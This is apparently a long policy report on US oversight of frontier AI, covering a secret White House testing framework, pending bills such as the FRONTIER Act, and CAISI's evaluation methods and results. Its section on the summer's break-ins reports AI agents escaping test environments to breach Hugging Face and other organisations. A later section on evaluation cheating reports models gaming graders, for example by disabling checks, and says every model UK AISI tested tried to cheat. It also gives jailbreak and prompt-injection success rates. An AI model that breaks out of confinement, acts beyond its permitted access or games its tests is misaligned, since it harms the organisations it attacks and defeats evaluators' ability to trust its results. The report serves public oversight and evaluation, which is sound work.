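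OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model to the process and found the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the same interview he spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, which suggests that the centre took part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had predicted that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. The centre's staff may therefore still do some of the testing, even if the security agencies are formally in charge.

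### The summer's break-ins

While officials were writing the framework, AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August Meta disclosed a similar breach by its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests.

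These incidents are good evidence that hacking by AI is a security problem, but weaker evidence for the framework. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model that it used only internally, which a review of nearly finished products would not have covered. In addition, a benchmark of hacking ability measures what a model can do when asked to attack, whereas these models attacked targets that nobody had given them.

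The incidents also show that testing can be dangerous. UK AISI is a government body with considerable experience, and it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. An American agency that tests stronger models will need better isolation, which is an argument for the framework's high-security environments.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The August framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly, according to Axios's sources. The new Super Intelligence Force took over the issue in October, and its charter requires it to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents. When the Force started work in mid-October, it told developers to report these incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

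Its head, Jay Clayton, had been director of national intelligence for only two months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. An intelligence chief normally stays out of domestic economic policy, but DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of it.

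The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The charter allows the president's team to extend the Force's work or hand its functions to a government agency.

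Clayton argues that the United States can deal with the risks better if it stays ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal. Officials told the newspaper that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, and the charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The Justice Department has since formed its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* names the task force as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group.

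So far the Force has combined the security agencies' leadership with the voluntary methods that Sacks prefers. Its members held the 3 December meeting with the Accord's six companies, where officials also repeated an assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An intelligence chief is well placed to make that judgement, because the agencies he oversees include the government's best codebreakers. Whether people believe the assessment depends partly on how much they trust a government that keeps its methods secret.

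### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They wanted to see the standards, the requirements, the structure of the process and its operational details, but accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

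The letter distinguishes between the contents of the tests and the procedures around them, and the administration has not answered this point. The government has good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, and perhaps the passing score. It is much harder to see how a foreign attacker would benefit from knowing which office receives a model, which agencies review it, or how the government protects a company's trade secrets.

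Secrecy about procedure also causes practical problems. People in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that a company that has not been briefed may decline to take part because it does not know what it would be agreeing to. If only the largest developers know the rules, their smaller competitors cannot prepare for them. This is the advantage for large companies that Sacks warns about, and here it results from secrecy in a voluntary system with no regulator. Members of Congress who want to write a law also have to do so without seeing the administration's rules.

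A deeper objection is that the policy could be applied unfairly. A critic told Fortune (2026) that giving the NSA's director so much discretion sets a "dangerous precedent", because the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this. But outsiders would have no way to notice if officials moved the threshold or applied it more strictly to one company. The company itself might not know, since the assessment is shared with it only as appropriate.

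The congressional intelligence committees could provide an independent check on a secret programme. They oversee classified work, and could compare how the NSA treated different developers without publishing test questions. The order does not require any report to the committees, or require the government or a developer to reveal afterwards that a review took place.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that a secret rulebook cannot hold companies in check. Both criticisms could be right about different companies. A developer that depends on government contracts may feel unable to refuse a review, while one with less to lose can ignore it. Publishing the list of participants would show how voluntary the process is.

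The administration's better argument is speed, since it completed the framework in 60 days and Congress has passed no comparable law. But because the process exists only by presidential order, a president can end it just as quickly, and the officials who run it can change the criteria from one model to the next.

### Dangers outside a cyber threshold

Hacking is a sensible place to start because governments can measure it fairly well and it is already causing damage. But the security case for testing also rests on the risk of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. A model trained mainly on biological data might give that kind of help but be poor at hacking, in which case it would never become a covered frontier model under the order's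 test.

Defenders of the threshold can answer that the best general-purpose models tend to be good at many things. A model with expert knowledge of virology will often be able to hack as well, and once it is covered, nothing in the order prevents officials from using their 30 days to test it for other dangers. This is a fair reply for the largest models from the largest companies, but it fails for specialised models and for models whose developers remove or hide hacking skills to stay below the threshold.

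The wider definition in the August framework might close this gap if "national security risks" covers biology, but the framework does not define the phrase, so the answer depends on which officials review the model. The centre's published tasks, by contrast, name biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside cybersecurity. Section 3 does not name the Energy Department, which knows more about nuclear weapons than any other civilian agency. If the department's scientists found that a model could help design a bomb, the order would give them no part in deciding whether the model was covered, and the order's benchmark would measure only the model's hacking ability.

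## The case for a testing body established in law

A president or commerce secretary can undo almost everything the centre now does. People who want Congress to act agree that this is a weakness, but they disagree on how much a law should change. The modest proposal is to write the centre's present tasks into statute, fund it better and leave testing voluntary. The ambitious one is to make outside testing compulsory for the largest developers and let the government stop a dangerous release.

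MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that when the centre got its present mission in 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said lawmakers should give it "sufficient resources and authority". Establishing the centre in law would help with resources but add little authority.

### Putting the present centre into a statute

Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee passed an earlier version of the act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The bill would establish the centre within NIST and have the agency develop voluntary standards, staged attacks on AI systems and ways to detect synthetic media. Its other provisions include prize competitions,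 public datasets and a coalition with allies on standards. It would also extend through 2035 NIST's special authority to hire technical experts, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation.

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is narrower. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The text prepared for the committee, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep most of the centre's current tasks: voluntary agreements with developers, tests of American and foreign models, and help with voluntary standards.

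Some of its provisions would strengthen the centre by letting it run classified evaluations as well as unclassified ones. The centre's director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The guaranteed seat would be a significant gain, because the June 2026 order doesn't mention the centre.

The bill also limits the centre by giving its director no power to make or enforce rules. The centre could publish its evaluations but would not have to, and information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This protects the frankness that supporters of a voluntary partner value. But if Congress later gave the Commerce Department power to stop model releases, the department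 might be unable to act on what a developer had voluntarily shown the centre.

The bill authorises a modest $20 million a year, twice what Congress set aside for the centre in 2026, but an authorisation only permits later spending. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment. According to Transformer, a procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 on specially paid experts, whose salaries could be as high as the vice president's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do roughly its present work "but maybe a little bit better".

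Industry has little reason to object to a stronger centre that cannot give it orders. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, endorsed the Senate bill in a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office. The association praised NIST's expertise and international influence but complained that the agency lacks resources.

Establishing the centre in law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it by press statement, and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. But it would not make the centre independent. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary would still choose the director, and the bill does not limit the reasons for dismissing the director. The bill's section on the centre would also expire after five years.

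### Moving the centre out of NIST

The House bill allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department or join another of its agencies. The study could also recommend new powers and funding. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre out of Commerce to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with a leading American product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons scientists.

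A move would also change how developers see the centre, and they might share less with a department that builds weapons than with a measurement agency. Moving the centre makes most sense if Congress also gives it duties that would be awkward for a measurement agency, such as licensing auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have given the centre such duties and moved it out of NIST, but kept it in the Commerce Department.

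### Licensed private auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would have provided $100 million for the centre and overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its main innovation was a market of private auditors, called independent verification organisations, whom the centre would license and oversee. IAPP's *A View from DC* traces the idea to an Illinois bill's requirement for independent audits, which the federal draft would have greatly expanded.

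Under a licensing system, officials decide which private auditors are competent and independent enough, and those auditors examine the companies. The government then does not have to hire every specialist itself, an advantage when frontier developers pay far more than it can. The draft would have required large developers to retain an auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

According to Transformer, the draft's limits on state laws went too far for most Democrats and left it with almost no chance of passing. Its sponsors then tried to pass the draft in pieces, and on 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, presents the act as a single national standard aimed at the most advanced models.

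The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer's duties grow with its size:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about a serious safety incident within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit each year whether they follow it.
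- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The last duty fixes a weakness of the White House Accord, under which an auditor only checks that a company's controls work as the company intends. Licensed auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. They would also look at models that a company uses only internally, like the one OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face break-in.

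An auditor must report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about each recommendation, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill itself sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, but it leaves the rules on when corrective action is mandatory to later regulations.

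The government can withdraw an auditor's licence if a model the auditor approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing.

The bill gives the centre no role and assigns licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. But somebody has to judge the tests that each auditor proposes, and the centre could help with that.

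### Power to stop a release

The government can already block a model, as it showed by using export controls against Mythos and Fable. The Institute for Law & AI objects that such powers may be legally questionable, were not designed for frontier AI, and give the affected company no due process. Companies and safety advocates would therefore both benefit from a statute, because companies would know the procedure and the government would have clear authority in an emergency.

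Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose an auditor concludes on 1 March that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals across a region. The auditor would have to tell the secretary by 4 March. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. A temporary order issued on 5 March would take effect immediately.

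The developer can ask for a hearing by 15 March, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The temporary order lapses by 19 April unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. The developer can't ask a federal court to rule on the order until then, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the secretary was right. Violating an order could cost it up to $10 million a day.

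The "imminent" standard is easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending, even if the disaster itself is not close. A secretary could therefore act against a model that makes an attack on that scale realistically possible. The summer's break-ins did far less damage and would mainly have triggered the duty to report incidents.

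The bill would also make these orders the only way the government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could use export controls only for other reasons.

A statute cannot make an administration use the power it grants, and an administration that dislikes regulation might not use it. Under the bill, the secretary alone decides whether to issue an order, and the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, can only advise. The secretary must notify Congress of every order, but need not report an auditor's warning that led to no order.

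The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would leave less to discretion by making testing a condition of release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would run the testing, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that had not complied could not release its model, even if the government had not shown that the model was dangerous.

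### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic has asked for a law three times in six months, changing the details each time. In June it called for mandatory independent tests and for legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies above certain levels of AI revenue or research spending, starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

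Anthropic privately circulated a weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress, almost certainly the FRONTIER Act.

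Both bills use the standard of imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ on what happens to a model while the risk is disputed. Under the FRONTIER Act it can be off the market in the meantime, whereas under Anthropic's bill it would stay available until a judge was convinced of the danger. Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, since it had fallen out with the administration that would issue the orders. But if the danger is real, leaving the model available during weeks of litigation could do far more harm than weeks of lost sales. A short emergency order followed by quick court review would address both concerns better than either bill.

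On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published a stronger plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He proposes five rules for frontier developers:

- assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it;
- submit to compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block an unsafe model;
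- give independent evaluators inside the company the access that an employee has;
- wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor;
- stop training or releasing more capable models unless safeguards have kept pace.

This version again includes licensed testers and leaves states free to go further. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that federal law would set only minimum safeguards. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm under ordinary civil law, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic is trying its own waiting period, but for 14 days.

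In the conservative National Review, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Critics on the left want to go further, and in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responds to the plan with his and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the plan's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

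### The proposals compared

A dash marks a point that published summaries leave open.

| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who can block a release, and on what proof | Money | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | The centre and federal test sites | No | Nobody | Federal funds for the centre, test sites and prizes | Stays in force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | The centre | No | Nobody | $20 million a year | Stays in force, but states may not use what companies tell the centre to regulate them |
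| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors licensed by the centre | Yes, for large developers | Auditors' recommendations do not bind developers | $100 million for the centre | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Private auditors licensed by a new under secretary | Yes, for very large developers; large ones need only a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own framework | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk; courts review afterwards | No sum; developers pay registration fees | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no time limit |
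| Anthropic's October bill | Evaluators without a licence | – | Government, after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | – | Overrides some laws |
| Amodei's November plan | Agencies or licensed outsiders | Yes | Government, if a model is unsafe or its safeguards lag behind its abilities | – | States may be stricter |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Energy Department | Yes | No release without compliance; no proof of danger needed | – | – |

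The conflict over state law may be harder to settle than the one over testing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' differing rules. Replacing them would be worthwhile for the public if the federal government enforces its own rules, but otherwise the country could end up with less oversight than California, New York and Illinois now provide. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue developers to enforce several of its rules.

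### Who chooses the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but each developer still chooses which licensed auditor to use. Because there are only a few very large developers, losing one as a client could ruin an auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. An auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the company it examined, because the company could not hire it again.

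The federation prefers a clearinghouse to a testing agency because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The federation argues that both decisions make expert agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight. But a president who can control an agency can probably control a clearinghouse too. The opt-in fee is also a weakness, because the developers with the most to hide could decline to pay it. A compulsory fee combined with neutral assignment of auditors would be more convincing.

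### Slow procedure, large firms and the wrong tests

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree of *The Lord of the Rings*. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers don't need a licensed auditor until a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, the first compulsory assessments of this kind might not begin until early 2029, by which time developers would have released and replaced several generations of models.

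Supporters can answer that the emergency power would apply from the day of signing. The bill also lets developers release models without prior approval, so it avoids the years of delay that David Sacks predicts from an approval agency. His objection applies much more to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The slow start is still a good reason to license existing evaluators provisionally while officials write the permanent rules.

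The bill places its heaviest duties on companies with over $5 billion in revenue, so the objection that regulation entrenches large firms is weak here. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the bill on this ground. The greater danger is that the thresholds exclude a developer whose model is dangerous. Audits apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending limits, so a company with $20 billion from investors and almost no sales would be exempt.

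Writing tests into law could also lock in the wrong ones, because a statute can require an audit before anyone knows how to do a good one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the opposite problem in a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan was precise about overriding state laws but vague about measurement methods, thresholds and who would do the assessing, even though the rest of the plan depended on these.

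The House bills handle this fairly well. They fix the duties and leave the methods to officials or auditors, who can change them without a new law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would have the centre define which systems it covers and update the definition. The exception is the threshold for computing used in training, which the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise but not lower. A dangerous model trained with less computing would therefore fall outside the law. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition. What a model can do, which the centre already knows how to test, would be a better trigger for the law than the size of the training run.

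### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the House Science Committee's vote in June. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the Senate bill is also in committee. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

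Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to help AI legislation, which has largely stalled under the Republicans. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. She sponsors the Senate's codification bill and published her own framework for frontier AI in October. The new majority will probably be less willing to override state laws. Even without a new statute, it can give the centre more money through the annual budget.

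Trump can veto any bill, and most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Establishing the centre in law has the best prospects, since a Republican-led committee has already backed it unanimously. A power to block releases would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. To get either, supporters may have to accept the limits on state law that most Democrats rejected in June.

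## What the centre's tests measure and what they have found

Every proposal for overseeing frontier AI depends on someone testing the models well. Developers already test their own models, and private firms test them too, so government tests are useful mainly if they find something that the others miss or don't disclose.

The best public evidence comes from five evaluations of Chinese models that the centre published between September 2025 and July 2026. These evaluations include American models mostly for comparison. The centre has also tested American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but has published much less about them.

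### How an evaluation is built

According to NIST, an evaluation combines a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, with an automatic way of marking the results. Some benchmarks are ordinary exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong. Others require a model to work as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model must repair 489 real faults in open-source programs. In the centre's CTF-Archive-Diamond, it must find a hidden string of text in each of 285 hacking puzzles.

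For agent tasks, evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. They also limit the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model may read and write. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, gives the fullest account of the centre's methods. The centre gave every model the same standard scaffold and a budget of 500,000 or one million weighted tokens on most agent tasks. Each output token counts in full, and each input token counts as a fraction of one.

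A small token budget can make a model look weaker than it is, because some models keep making progress well beyond that limit. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its largest hacking tests. The two institutes count tokens differently, but the gap between their limits is large enough that the centre's scores probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

The number of attempts also matters. A business wants an agent that succeeds nearly every time, while a criminal may need only one success in ten attempts, so an average success rate is more useful to the business. UK AISI also warns that averages can hide how agents reached their results, which it investigated by studying almost 6,400 transcripts of test runs.

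Small choices in how a test is set up also change the scores. The centre used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The centre also has to decide which version of each model to compare. Developers usually protect a hosted model by training it to refuse some requests and adding separate filters to block others. To measure the most that American models could do, the centre tested versions with the filters off, which the public cannot use. It turned the filters back on to test the safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account could run only the second kind of test, so the centre needs the developers' cooperation for the first.

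### Contaminated data and models that cheat

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. To guard against models that have trained on published questions, the centre built PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language.

Models can also cheat during tests. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for the centre, described two ways this happens. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, such as an online guide to the puzzle. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by disabling a check in the program it was told to repair.

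The centre searched its old test records for both types of cheating. According to CAISI (2025), three AI models scored each transcript for signs of cheating, and the centre counted cases where their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Staff then confirmed the successful cases by hand. The share of runs that succeeded through cheating ranged from 0.1% for one type of cheating on SWE-Bench Verified to 4.8% on the centre's version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. These are minimum figures because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

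Every successful case of cheating that CAISI lists by name involved an American model. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3 and none by any other model, including DeepSeek's. Cheating may therefore have inflated American models' scores in the centre's comparisons with Chinese models. But the effect was small, because GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, and removing three successes would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points.

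*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI changed its methods afterwards. The centre took coding tests offline, limited hacking tests to approved websites and software downloads, and rewrote unclear instructions. One old rule had forbidden models to look up any further details of a flaw, but the new rule lets them inspect the program's source code, as human researchers normally would.

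These precautions have become more important. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The British rates are higher than the centre's partly because they include failed attempts, while the centre counts only successes. Evaluators who don't check the transcripts may report scores that partly reflect cheating rather than skill.

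### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published the first of the five evaluations on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

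The differences in security were much larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

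In December the centre reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it still trailed the leading American ones. However, Kimi beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 82.2% and by 84.3% to 66.7%, and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of them. It was weaker as an agent, solving 40% of the puzzles on Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1.

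The centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. American developers have little commercial reason to run such a test in four languages, so it is a good example of useful work for a government body.

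### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the value of secret tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest evidence that outside testing can correct a developer's claims about its model. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's report of 1 May 2026 put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

The table shows some of the scores behind this result, along with those that the centre later published for GLM-5.2.

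| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs; unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
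| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated | 39% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public tests of mathematics, science and software repair, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which is unpublished. Either DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, or the unpublished tests measure skills at which the model is worse. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and either one gives a buyer reason to distrust a developer's own selection of results.

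An evaluator can report results selectively too, but the centre says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

### Turning scores into months

To sum up many benchmarks in one number, the centre uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

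p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For this report, the results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The centre gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI converts the models' abilities into ratings like those of chess players, in which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

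| Model | Rating | Odds relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chance on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.75 times | 43% |

The lag is the time since American models reached the same rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag is about eight months. The centre also fits a straight line through the ratings of each country's best models over time, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead.

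American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, or 58 a month, so the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating equals about two weeks of progress. That margin does not cover the choice of benchmarks, which can matter much more.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that the centre reported for both models. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles. Yet the centre rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was released four months later, in December 2025. Between the two assessments, the centre had added a hacking benchmark and dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly. These changes probably explain part of the difference in ratings, in which case the choice of tests can change the centre's estimate by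 months.

A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6. The hacking gap matters more to anyone defending a network.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

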